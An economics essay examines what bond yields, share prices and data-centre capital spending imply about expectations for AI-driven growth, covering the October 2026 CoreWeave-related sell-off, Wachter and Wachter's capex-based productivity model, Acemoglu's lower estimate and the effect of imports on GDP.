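CitriniResearch also uses the term "ghost GDP" for output that the national accounts record but that never circulates through the economy. But if spending collapsed, measured output would soon fall too, because GDP counts goods that somebody buys or that firms add to their inventories, and no firm keeps stockpiling goods it can't sell.

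### When demand could still fall short

A shortfall is still possible despite these replies. Beckworth describes three models that the economist Alex Imas used to test the scenario. In the first, income moves from workers to owners of capital, who spend less of it. In the second, the economy is in secular stagnation, in which people chronically want to save more than firms want to invest. In the third, workers who lose income save less, so the economy ends up with less capital. Beckworth thinks all three rest on extreme assumptions.

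As in Fornaro and Wolf's model, demand falls short when income moves to people who save more of it and interest rates can't fall far enough for firms to invest the extra saving. This happens only if the government doesn't replace the lost spending.

The Fed's policy rate was near 4% in autumn 2026, so it had some room to cut. High inflation would have made it reluctant to do so, but a collapse in consumer spending would have reduced inflation. A recession of a year or two requires much weaker assumptions than the endless decline in the scenario, because workers lose their pay at once, while new investment and new laws take time. Many of those workers also have debts that don't shrink with their income.

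### What set off the scare of October 2026

In mid-October 2026, AI shares fell sharply and so did Treasury yields, even though two reports showed inflation getting worse. This looks at first like the Citrini forecast coming true:

| Date | News | S&P 500 | Nasdaq | Ten-year yield at close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October | Consumer prices up 3.7% over the year; CoreWeave's bonds and shares plunge | −1.1% | −1.9% | 5.19% |
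| 15 October | Producer prices up 1.3% in a month | +0.3% | +0.1% | 5.10% |
| 16 October | Chip shares fall again | −1.1% | −2.1% | 5.09% |

CoreWeave, the company at the centre of the scare, rents out computing power for AI and borrows heavily to buy the chips. It had about $50 billion of debt, and analysts expected it to lose $2.13 billion in 2026 on revenue of nearly $13 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg. On 14 October its shares fell by 15.5% and the yield on its bonds rose above 15%. The cost of insuring its debt against default reached about 1,000 basis points, or 10% of the insured sum each year. If lenders would lose half their money in a default, that price implies a default rate of 20% a year, or a 63% chance of default within five years. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge for taking on the risk.

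Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, found the immediate cause of the selling "tough to pinpoint", but thought rising interest rates might have contributed. The order of events supports this. The ten-year Treasury yield jumped from below 5.17% to above 5.32% after the report on consumer prices, according to The Korea Times' *US stocks drop to their worst day since July as inflation worsens* (2026). Higher yields raise the cost of refinancing debt for companies like CoreWeave. As investors grew more worried about AI borrowing, they bought Treasury bonds, and the yield reversed most of its rise by the end of the day.

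Worries about AI revenue had already been growing. 凤凰网's *本月第二次，AI领域上演“砸塌美债收益率”式大跌* (2026) reports that chip shares and Treasury yields fell together on 8 October after news that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion lower than investors had thought. It also quotes an analyst's estimate that CoreWeave pays about 9% on its debt and earns about 1% on its assets. CBS News' *Tech stocks tumble as AI debt fears rattle Wall Street* (2026) also blames AI borrowing for the fall on 16 October, so the scare was about whether AI builders could pay their debts rather than about AI replacing workers.

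Other share prices support this explanation. On 15 October, eight of the 11 sectors in the S&P 500 rose, and Nike gained more than 5%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks recover as sliding Treasury yields offset hot inflation data* (2026). Investors who expected mass unemployment would probably not have bought shares in a company that sells trainers. Altoona Mirror's *US markets weighed down by an extended tech sell-off* (2026) reports that the next day, all but seven of the index's 75 technology shares fell, compared with only slightly more than half of all its shares, so most shares outside technology must have risen or held steady.

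Spreads widened mainly for the weakest borrowers. MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026) puts the spread on bonds rated CCC, near the bottom of the scale, at 12.67 percentage points on 13 October, up from 9.04 in early May. The average for all high-yield bonds, those rated below investment grade, was only 3.16 points, and it would have risen further if investors had been fearful across the market.

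None of the four beliefs in the first table fits this pattern well. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) offers a better explanation, which is that investors feared AI builders would run short of money and the US economy would grow more slowly without their spending. Yardeni cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that data-centre operators need $8.5 trillion of revenue by 2030 to earn a healthy return and are on course for $3.6 trillion. Less building would lower yields because firms would borrow less and investors would expect slower growth. In the Citrini scenario, by contrast, yields fall because AI works so well that consumers lose their incomes.

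The news about growth was worse than share prices suggested. On 15 October the 30-year yield fell by 0.10 percentage points. If real yields fell by as much, that alone should have raised share prices by 1% to 2%, but the S&P 500 gained only 0.3%. Even so, investors did not expect a slump. Traders put the chance of a rate increase by December at 88%, and they would have expected cuts if they had thought consumer spending was about to collapse.

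Edwards (2026), in *It's another horrible day in the markets*, links another market fall on 23 October partly to reports that OpenAI had to accept a lower valuation from investors. By early November the ten-year yield was half a percentage point below its October peak. ING had estimated that AI added only 0.2 points to long-term yields, so either that estimate is too low or much of the fall had other causes, such as a temporary rush into safe assets.

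### Firms whose workers' tasks AI can do

The three episodes show which firms investors feared for. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) instead examines whether, in the weeks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, investors expected firms to gain from having staff whom AI could replace. The researchers scored how far generative AI could do the tasks in each occupation, then measured each listed US firm's exposure by its mix of occupations. They tracked a portfolio that bought shares in the most exposed firms and bet against the least exposed.

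The portfolio earned 5% in two weeks. A later version of the paper, *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024), gives the return as 0.44% a day, or about 4.5% over ten trading days. The effect was stronger for firms that owned more data and was separate from any gains from selling AI products.

The gains seem to have come from lower labour costs. According to the summary of the findings in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"* (Dessaint, 2025), exposed firms earned more after the release but may not have sold more, and they advertised fewer jobs. Analysts also raised their forecasts of these firms' earnings but not of their sales.

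A 5% gain does not imply mass layoffs, however. A firm worth 100 might earn a profit of 5 and pay its staff 25. If its value rises by 5% because investors expect permanently higher profits, the expected increase is 0.25 a year, or 1% of the payroll. The study also compares exposed firms only with other firms, over two weeks after one event, so it cannot show whether AI raised the value of companies as a whole.

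Investors seem to have changed their minds about some of these firms by 2026. Software and legal information companies have many staff whose tasks AI can do, yet their shares fell, probably because AI had begun to threaten their products as well as their employees' jobs. Cutting staff costs with AI doesn't help a firm if its customers use the same AI instead of buying its products.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) estimates each firm's exposure to AI from how strongly its share price moves with growth in AI use. It tracks that growth with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many AI models. A portfolio that bought the most exposed shares and bet against the least exposed earned 0.604% a week. Retailers tended to benefit when AI use grew, while health companies and makers of non-durable goods tended to suffer.

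That return would compound to about 37% a year, which is unlikely to last. It may reflect a run of good news about AI that investors had not expected. The high return also fits poorly with Chen's idea that people buy AI shares as insurance against losing their wages, because they should then accept lower returns on those shares. A share price that moves with AI use does not show whether AI is replacing a firm's workers, helping them or bringing in customers.

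### What shareholders' gains say about workers

Suppose a firm has revenue of 100, pays its staff 50 and has other costs of 30. AI could affect it in several ways:

| What happens | Revenue | Pay | Other costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| The firm cuts staff and its prices hold | 100 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| The firm cuts staff, but competition lowers its prices by 15% | 85 | 40 | 30 | 15 |
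| The same staff sell 20% more and get a 10% raise | 120 | 55 | 36 | 29 |

When the firm cuts staff, workers lose 10 whether shareholders gain or lose. When the same staff sell more, shareholders gain almost as much as from the most profitable layoffs, but workers are better off. The share price alone does not show which of these outcomes investors expect. Sales forecasts and hiring data help, so the evidence on job postings matters more for workers than the 5% return does.

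Share prices also don't show what happens to workers after they leave a firm. If they quickly find other work at similar pay, shareholders can gain from layoffs without consumer demand falling. If they don't, shops and consumer lenders should eventually suffer, and a long fall in their shares together with lower bond yields would be a more worrying sign than a fall in software shares. A fall in AI shares doesn't make office jobs safer either, because if CoreWeave went bankrupt, its chips would still run, probably for a new owner who had paid less for them.

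## How well investors foresee technological change

A price is only as good a forecast as the judgment of the people trading. Economists call a market efficient if its prices reflect all public information, so that nobody can expect to earn more than a fair return for risk by trading on that information. Chow and colleagues start from this idea and add that even an efficient price is "almost certainly wrong", because later events will show that it was too high or too low. It is still the best guess, since nobody can know in advance which it will be.

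A price can be wrong even when investors can't easily profit from the error. Suppose a security pays $100 if transformative AI arrives by 2056 and nothing otherwise, and it sells for $10. Ignoring interest, the price is right if the public evidence supports a probability of 10%. If the evidence supports 30%, the price is too low, but a buyer may have to wait 30 years for the money, and by then an extra $100 may be worth nothing to anyone. The price could stay at $10 because investors have too little to gain from correcting it. Treating low bond yields as a reason to expect slow AI progress assumes that prices are right, but most of the evidence shows only that they are hard to beat.

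That evidence also comes mostly from short horizons. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed ForecastBench, a test in which AI models and people try to improve on prices from prediction markets. By August 2026, 442 forecasters had done worse than the price they were given, and none had beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested. By contrast, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports a start-up founder's claim that the company's AI is beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes the claim, though founders whose systems lost money have less reason to discuss their results.

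Chow and colleagues give the example of lithium producers, whose shares rose by 461% after the US announced hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, although the government had not revealed that the bombs used lithium. But some people already knew about the lithium, and their trades may have moved the price, whereas nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive.

The Covid-19 pandemic is a closer comparison, because investors had to interpret public information about something unfamiliar. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum urged concern on 26 January 2020, but US shares did not begin to crash until 20 February. Some commenters on Chow and colleagues' post call this delay a clear failure. Another points out that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases. Even if the critics are right, investors were about a month late, which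 would matter little for a 30-year bond.

### How to bet on transformative AI

An investor who thinks long-term real rates are too low can short long-term bonds by borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later, ideally at a lower price. Chow and colleagues calculate that if investors adopted Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of transformative AI, the 30-year real yield would be about three percentage points higher. A fund of long inflation-linked bonds with a duration of 20 years would lose about 45% of its value. They give the loss as 60%, but they get this by multiplying 3 by 20, which overstates the effect of large changes in yields. They estimate the potential gain from shorting the whole Treasury market at $1 trillion or more.

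The alternative is to borrow at a fixed rate and spend the money now. In the post's example, a person thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year and can borrow $10 at a real rate of zero, so they expect to repay only $5 on average. Borrowing stays attractive until the rate reaches 100%. This plan works even if other investors never change their minds, and Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists could use it to pay for AI safety research.

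However, few people can borrow as cheaply as the US government. Someone who believes there is a 50% chance of extinction or extreme abundance within 30 years could justify paying up to 2.3 percentage points more per year on a loan due in 30 years. If a bank charges 2.5 points more than the Treasury pays, that person gains nothing by borrowing.

Short sellers face a different problem, because they may have to wait years for other investors to agree with them. Suppose a fund manager is certain that the 30-year real yield should be three percentage points higher, so that shorting the bonds will earn 45% when other investors agree. Holding the position costs 1% of its value a year, and the fund's clients want another 4% a year for the risk that yields fall first. The bet then has to earn an average of 5% a year, which requires at least an 11% chance each year that other investors will agree,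 or an average wait of at most nine years. A manager who expects to wait 15 years will not short the bonds. If everyone who sees the mistake reasons this way, the yield can stay three points too low.

Investors also need to receive their winnings while money is still useful to them. Suppose that in half of cases other investors change their minds only when extinction is imminent, or when AI has made everyone so rich that money hardly matters. The required chance then doubles to 22% a year, and the longest acceptable average wait falls to four and a half years. Chow and colleagues reply that this worry assumes a very sudden takeover by AI. If dangerous or highly productive AI develops over several years, investors should notice in time for early sellers to spend their profits.

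Many professionals could not make the bet even if they wanted to. One commenter says that nobody at the trading firm Jane Street bets the firm's money on interest rates over several years. To make such a bet, an employee would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars.

These limits matter less to investors who already own long-term bonds. A pension fund that expected yields to jump could switch to short-term bonds without borrowing. Long-term yields can stay far too low only if most owners of long-term bonds are not convinced that yields will jump, or have another reason to hold the bonds, such as pensions to pay in 30 years.

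### What the bets have earned since 2023

The table follows the bond bet from January 2023, when Chow and colleagues published their post. It shows the approximate price of an inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment of $1,000 in January 2053. All amounts are in January 2023 dollars. The prices are based on monthly average yields from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, except in the last row, which uses the yield on a single day.

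| Date | 30-year real yield | Price of the bond | Gain from selling it short in January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 1.42% | $655 | – |
| October 2023 | 2.48% | $488 | $167 |
| September 2024 | 1.93% | $582 | $73 |
| May 2026 | 2.73% | $488 | $167 |
| 3 December 2026 | 3.31% | $427 | $228 |

The bond has lost 35% of its value since January 2023. The short seller made most of the gain in the first nine months and nothing more between October 2023 and May 2026. The yield rose by a quarter of a percentage point in that second period, just enough to offset the increase in the bond's value as its payment came closer. Someone who shorted the bond in October 2023 with a position three times as large as their own money would have lost more than half of that money by September 2024.

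The best time to bet against long-term bonds was before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when most investors had not heard of a chatbot that could write essays. The 30-year real yield rose by two percentage points in the year before the release, more than in the four years since. Mauck (2026) reports in *$100,000 in TLT at the 2020 Peak Is Down More Than 40%* that a popular fund of long-term Treasury bonds was still more than 40% below its 2020 peak in August 2026, even with interest included.

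Shares earned more than the bond bet. On 2 December 2026 the S&P 500 closed at 7,401 and the Nasdaq at 24,689, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). Before dividends, they had gained 93% and 136% since the end of 2022, when they stood at about 3,840 and 10,466. After inflation the S&P 500 gained about 70%, twice as much as the bond bet earned without borrowed money. An investor who bought an index fund without considering AI therefore earned more than one who followed the interest-rate argument, although an investor could do both, because brokers accept shares as security for short sales.

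People who expected transformative AI soon could have made far more by buying Nvidia shares, which rose eightfold between January 2023 and November 2024. But the theory gave them no particular reason to do so, since faster growth can raise or lower share prices. Nvidia's investors profited because AI companies bought a huge number of chips, and they would have profited just as much if they had expected AI to be only an ordinary commercial success.

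### Yields and shares in the internet boom

The late 1990s are the best test of whether long-bond investors can foresee a new technology's effects, because inflation-linked Treasury bonds already existed. The 30-year real yield reached 4.39% on 10 January 2000, according to Commodities Chart's *US 30-Year Treasury Real Interest Rates*, while Trading Economics' *United States 30 Year TIPS Yield* gives the record since 1999 as 4.40%. The federal government was running a surplus, so heavy borrowing cannot explain the high yield. Hopes of lasting growth probably explain part of it, and another part was compensation for holding a type of bond that had existed for only three years and was hard to sell.

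Share prices peaked two months later. The Nasdaq then fell by more than three quarters in two and a half years and did not return to its peak until 2015. Yet for a while productivity grew as quickly as optimists had hoped. According to official US figures, output per hour grew by about 3% a year between 1995 and 2005, roughly twice the rate of the previous two decades. Some of the fastest growth came in 2002 and 2003, when share prices were near their lowest. After 2005, productivity growth fell back to about 1.5% a year.

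Share investors were therefore right about the technology but overestimated how much the listed companies would earn from it. Real bond yields stayed high for longer than share prices did. In October 2001, after the Nasdaq had lost about two thirds of its value, a 30-year inflation-linked bond still sold at a real yield of 3.465%, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). If that yield reflected an expectation of 30 years of fast growth, the expectation was wrong, because the US economy has grown by only about 2% a year since 2000. By December 2012 the 30-year real yield had fallen to 0.33%. Someone who had bet against such a bond in January 2000, expecting computers to push real yields even higher, would have seen it more than triple in value after inflation.

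Investors may have made the opposite mistake about timing in the 1970s. If Hobijn and Jovanovic are right that shares in old firms fell in 1973 because investors foresaw cheap computing, investors reacted more than 20 years before the gains appeared in productivity statistics. That account is disputed, but it suggests that even when investors correctly foresee a technology's effects, share prices can be a poor guide to when those effects will arrive.

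Halperin thinks AI could follow the pattern of the late 1990s for some time. He told the Mercatus Center that AI companies might earn a great deal and growth might surge without reaching 30% a year in the next five years. He said much faster growth could still come 20 years from now. In that case, neither Silicon Valley's expectations nor the bond market's pricing would soon be proven wrong.

### How other forecasters have done

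In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

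Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI's progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics until about 2054, but it had done so by autumn 2026. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to be $90 billion at the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July. Todd had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of the year. By September it could solve 94%.

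The superforecasters' poor results seem to conflict with Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which found them about as accurate as domain experts on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. But that tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and forecasters who judge slow-moving risks well may do badly on a technology that improves as fast as AI.

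In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims that superintelligence was imminent. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that panel members raised their expectations of AI's impact within nine months. If forecasts keep moving in the same direction, the early ones were probably too cautious.

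Share investors seem to have been too cautious as well. The Nasdaq gained about 24% a year after 2022, far more than the 8% to 10% investors usually require, so either profits exceeded expectations or investors became much more willing to bear risk. Bond investors appear to have expected little immediate effect on economic growth, and so far they have been right. Todd notes that most forecasters also correctly expected little immediate effect on GDP and employment.

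The good forecasting record of AI company leaders doesn't settle whether they or bond investors are right about growth, because Todd tested their forecasts of what AI can do and how much it earns, while bond yields depend on consumption across the whole economy. AI can do research mathematics years earlier than expected without making most people much richer. Company staff have seen unreleased models, so they know more about capabilities, but this helps them less in judging how quickly hospitals or builders will use AI. Many also own shares in their employers, which gives them a reason to be optimistic. Still, Halperin points out that people in San Francisco have staked tens of billions of dollars and their own careers on rapid change, so bond traders are not the only ones who lose if they are wrong.

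### Whether disagreement with the market is a reason to doubt oneself

Chow and colleagues argue that people who expect transformative AI soon should become less confident when they see low real rates, because bond investors have a lot of money at stake and people who bet against them usually lose. One commenter disagrees, arguing that a price combines the thinking of traders, so it contains no information about how transformative AI would affect interest rates if traders have never considered the question.

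How much bond yields should change a person's forecast depends on how likely it is that the yields reflect serious thought about AI. Suppose a person's own analysis puts the chance of transformative AI within 30 years at 40%, while bond yields imply 5%. Suppose also that they would adopt the 5% if the yields reflect serious thought about AI, and keep their 40% otherwise. If they think there is a 75% chance that the yields do, their estimate should fall to about 14%. If they think there is only a 25% chance, it should fall to about 31%.

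Defenders of the market reply that traders don't need to have thought about AI already, because anyone who noticed that others had overlooked it could make a fortune. This argument is good if the profit would come within a few years, but much weaker if a fund manager might have to wait 15 years for it, or might receive it just before money becomes useless.

The claim that bond investors ignore AI has also become less plausible since 2023. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields moved around the time of AI releases in 2023 and 2024, although chance may account for some of the pattern. By 2026, strategists at ING and JPMorgan Private Bank were publicly discussing AI's effect on yields, but only in terms of ordinary productivity gains and corporate borrowing. Investors can consider both without estimating the chance of extinction or of 30% growth.

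Another commenter on the 2023 post takes a middle position, arguing that many investors probably have a rough view about transformative AI in the next five or perhaps ten years, but hardly any have one about the next 30. As evidence, the commenter cites technology investors such as SoftBank, which had used such predictions to justify their spending. If so, the low ten-year real yields of early 2023 were reasonable evidence against transformative AI by 2033, but the 30-year yields were little evidence about the two decades after that.

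## What data-centre spending implies about expected growth

A firm that builds data centres has to expect someone to pay for using them, whereas a trader can hold a bond without forming a view about AI. Suppose a firm buys $100 of servers that lose a quarter of their value each year, and its investors want a 15% return. After wages and electricity, the firm has to earn $40 from the servers in the first year: $25 to cover the loss in value and $15 for investors. On the same assumptions, $755 billion of capital expenditure (capex) has to earn about $300 billion in the first year. Firms that earn far less than they need lose heavily, so their spending is some evidence of what their managers expect.

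Wachter and Wachter use this reasoning to estimate how much growth AI firms are counting on. They added up the capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

| Year | Capex of the five firms | Relative to US GDP | Relative to US private fixed investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% | 13.7% |
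| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% | 19.2% |

Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. The percentages for AI somewhat overstate AI investment's share of the US economy, because the five firms also build abroad.

Spending plans have grown since Wachter and Wachter made their forecast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four firms other than Oracle spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. The $65 billion forecast for Oracle brings the total to about $800 billion. Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend considerably more in 2027. Alphabet's commitments to future purchases rose from $332 billion at the end of March to $924 billion at the end of September, so it could not easily cancel all of that spending.

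### From spending to productivity

Wachter and Wachter divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. In each sector,

output = productivity^(2/3) × capital^(1/3).

Firms in the AI sector keep building until the last dollar of capital earns 40 cents a year, as in the server example. If productivity rises by a factor of m, existing machines earn more than that, so firms build more. They stop when capital has also risen by a factor of m, because the last dollar then earns 40 cents again. The amount they build therefore indicates how large a rise in productivity they expect.

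The calculation has three steps:

1. In 2022 the five firms spent $155 billion. If that just replaced the quarter of their capital that wore out each year, they owned $620 billion of it.
2. From 2024 to 2027 they spend $2,452 billion. This has to replace $155 billion of worn-out capital in the first year, expand the stock from 620 to 620m, and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years: 2,452 = 155 + 620(m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × 620m.
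3. Solving for m gives 2.69, so the firms are behaving as if productivity in the AI sector had risen about 2.7-fold.

In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter stresses that this figure applies to AI capital, not the whole economy. Its effect on GDP is much smaller. The firms end up with about $1.05 trillion more capital. In the model, owners of capital receive a third of the AI sector's output, so a dollar of capital that earns 40 cents corresponds to $1.20 of output. The extra capital therefore corresponds to about $1.26 trillion of extra output a year, or roughly 5% of GDP.

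The 5% figure is less sensitive than the m of 2.7 to how much of the 2022 spending was for AI. Some of that spending went on things like Amazon's warehouses. If only half of it was for AI and the other half continued unchanged, m would be 4.4. But the larger multiple would apply to a smaller sector, so the extra capital and the 5% would stay the same.

The assumed share of output that goes to capital matters much more. Data centres employ few people, so that share may be high. If their owners received two thirds of the AI sector's output instead of one third, the same construction would add only about 2.6% to GDP.

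### Two more possible jumps

Wachter and Wachter then allow for two further jumps in AI productivity of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a probability of 50%. This produces three scenarios:

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI share of output | Addition to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% |

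The moderate scenario adds an average of about 0.8 percentage points a year to growth over seven years. Jessica Wachter compares this increase to the IT boom of the 1990s.

The paper's abstract gives the highest addition to GDP by 2030 as 58 percentage points, but its introduction gives about 40. The paper does not explain the difference, but its settings reproduce both numbers and show that about 40 is the figure for 2030. Under those settings, productivity jumps at once, but each year firms close only a third of the gap between the capital they have and the capital they want. In 2030 they would own between $4 trillion and $5 trillion of AI capital and want almost $13 trillion, and GDP would be about 40% higher than without AI. It would be a little over 50% higher by 2032, and 58% higher only once firms had built everything they wanted.

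Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% probabilities to represent maximum uncertainty, not from investment data, and the results depend heavily on them. AI adds 26% to GDP when averaged over the three scenarios, but would add 8.5% if each further jump had a probability of 10%. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, describes the moderate scenario as the most useful for decisions because the others rest on these speculative jumps.

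Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the annual probability of a jump in AI productivity after 2030. In May 2026 the dividend yield of the S&P 500, which is dividends as a share of prices, was 1.06%. They add a 30-year real yield of 2.7% to an equity premium of 5% to get a required real return of about 8%. Since the dividend yield equals the required return minus dividend growth, investors must expect real dividends to grow by about 7% a year. A jump raises AI productivity by 169%, so a 4% chance of one each year produces average growth of about 7%.

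The paper's forecast of 7% long-run growth therefore comes from share prices, and data-centre spending determines only the size of each jump. The paper also attributes all dividend growth to AI. If dividends would have grown by 2% a year without AI, the yearly probability of a jump falls to about 3%. With an equity premium of 4% as well, it falls to about 2.4%.

The predictions for asset returns depend on how large the AI sector becomes. At the paper's preferred level of risk aversion, the model gives these changes:

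| Size of the AI sector | Safe interest rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 8% of output (moderate) | +0.2 points | Almost no change |
| Stays at 39% of output (singularity) | +0.5 points | +0.6 points |
| Becomes the whole economy | +0.5 points | +3.1 points |

The three-point rise in the equity premium reported in the abstract therefore requires AI to take over the whole economy. The premium rises because everyone in the model gains from a jump, so stocks pay most when people are already rich. In Chen's model, households miss out on the gains, so AI stocks serve as insurance. If investors expected the AI sector to take over in the way Wachter and Wachter model, they should be demanding a much larger premium, but the BIS finds that premiums have shrunk.

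### Why firms might build too much

The calculation assumes that firms invest wisely. In their slides, Wachter and Wachter treat the 2.7 figure as a lower bound on the productivity gain that managers expect, because the calculation assumes managers expect no profit beyond the required return. They also treat it as an upper bound on the true gain, because managers may be too optimistic.

Firms may also build data centres to protect profits they already have. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google's search revenue grew by 12% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 17% in the second, and that investors fear AI is drawing users away from search. Suppose a firm would lose $40 billion a year of existing profit to rivals unless it had its own AI. At 40 cents of earnings per dollar of capital, the firm could justify owning $100 billion of data centres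 just to prevent that loss. Wachter and Wachter's method would count this as $120 billion of new output, although the firm has only kept its existing profit.

Competition for a market that only one firm can win can have a similar effect. If five firms compete for a market worth $300 billion to the winner, and each thinks it has a one-in-three chance, each is willing to spend $100 billion, for a total of $500 billion. Wachter and Wachter model this possibility by treating each firm as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied rise in productivity then ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. Every firm's spending therefore requires high expectations, but the expectations of all five cannot be met if only one survives.

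Higher prices can also raise spending in a way that looks like a bet on productivity. When Meta raised its capex forecast in April 2026, it cited higher component prices as the main reason. Wachter and Wachter assume that a dollar buys as much capital in 2027 as in 2022. If chips cost more for the same computing power, part of the increase in capex adds no capacity.

Managers may take more risk when other people bear the losses. A $100 project with a 40% chance of paying $200, and otherwise nothing, loses $20 on average. But if lenders provide $80 and ask for only $80 back, shareholders put in $20 and receive $48 on average, so they want to go ahead. Lenders who understood the risk would ask for $200 back if the project succeeded, which would leave shareholders nothing. The problem arises only if lenders misjudge the risk or expect a government rescue. Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum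 that the model leaves out rescues.

This explanation fits the largest firms less well, because they have paid for most of their data centres out of profits. But that is changing. At Fitzgerald's four firms, free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capex) fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Their shareholders have also become less patient. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% after its October results and Amazon's by about 7%, though both companies had also missed forecasts for revenue and earnings.

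There is also good evidence of demand. Chittum reports that in the third quarter, revenue at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew by 48% and Google's cloud revenue more than doubled. Microsoft's finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply. The cloud firms clearly have real customers, but some of them are AI developers who rent computers to train new models. Their payments show that other firms are also betting on AI, but provide little evidence about whether it has made the wider economy more productive.

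### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so much lower

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI will raise total factor productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. Total factor productivity is output relative to the combined amount of labour and capital that produces it. Wachter and Wachter describe even their moderate scenario, a 5% gain, as ten times larger than such estimates, but about a third of that gain comes from having more capital, which total factor productivity excludes. The remaining 3.5% or so is five times Acemoglu's figure and arrives over a shorter period.

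Acemoglu starts from the work that AI can do. In this approach,

gain in productivity = share of the economy's tasks affected × average saving on those tasks.

If AI reduced costs by 15% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity would rise by 0.75%. For productivity to rise by 3.5% at the same average saving, AI would have to affect 23% of the economy.

Wachter and Wachter's most important assumption is that firms have good reason to spend so much on data centres, so they need no evidence about the tasks AI can do. Acemoglu's method does not use capital spending, and his estimate would be the same if firms built twice as many data centres. If he is right about what AI can do, many of the data centres will earn far less than their owners need.

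The two methods also treat payments for AI differently. Suppose a firm pays $10 million for AI to do work that used to cost it $12 million in wages. Acemoglu's method counts the $2 million saving. Wachter and Wachter count the AI sector's $10 million as extra output and assume that output elsewhere stays the same. Their estimate is about right if the displaced workers become equally productive in other jobs. If the workers stay unemployed, total output does not rise.

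Both estimates could be too low because they leave out gains that could be large. Wachter and Wachter do not count the benefits of cheaper AI to other sectors, and a calculation based on existing tasks misses new products and faster research. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the boom they infer is "in investment data, but not yet in productivity data".

### How imports cancel much of the boost to GDP

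Spending on data centres enters GDP as investment, but the part that goes on foreign equipment also enters as imports, with a minus sign:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports.

Suppose a US firm spends $100 billion on a data centre, including $60 billion on imported servers. Investment rises by $100 billion and imports by $60 billion, so US GDP rises by $40 billion. Subtracting imports removes the part of the investment that other countries produced; it does not mean that the imports make the US poorer. Nvidia designs its chips in the US, but factories in Asia make most of them, and many of the finished servers come from Mexico.

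Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, estimate that investment in computers and software added more than one percentage point to annualised US growth in the first quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports, but only about 0.3 points after. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They put the average net contribution at around 20% of growth, although their rounded quarterly figures imply about 15%. These estimates cover all information technology, so AI's own contribution may have been smaller. The Fed economists' estimate for the first quarter of 2026, 0.73 points net of imports, is about a third of growth.

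One widely quoted calculation attributed 92% of the growth in US demand in the first half of 2025 to information technology. It measured what Americans bought, including imports.

Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. The increase in the five firms' capex from $381 billion in 2025 to about $800 billion in 2026 equals 1.3% of US GDP, before subtracting imports and spending on construction abroad. If the firms spent $800 billion again in 2027, their capex would add nothing to growth that year, even if AI were working well, and if they spent less, it would reduce growth.

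Completed data centres can add to GDP in other ways. Household subscriptions to chatbots count as consumption, and sales to foreign firms count as exports. When a US carmaker pays for AI, the payment is a business cost, so it adds to GDP only if the carmaker produces more or frees workers to produce something else. When an AI developer rents computers to train a model, national accounts can record the cost as investment in research. So some of the revenue from data centres still reflects spending on building AI.

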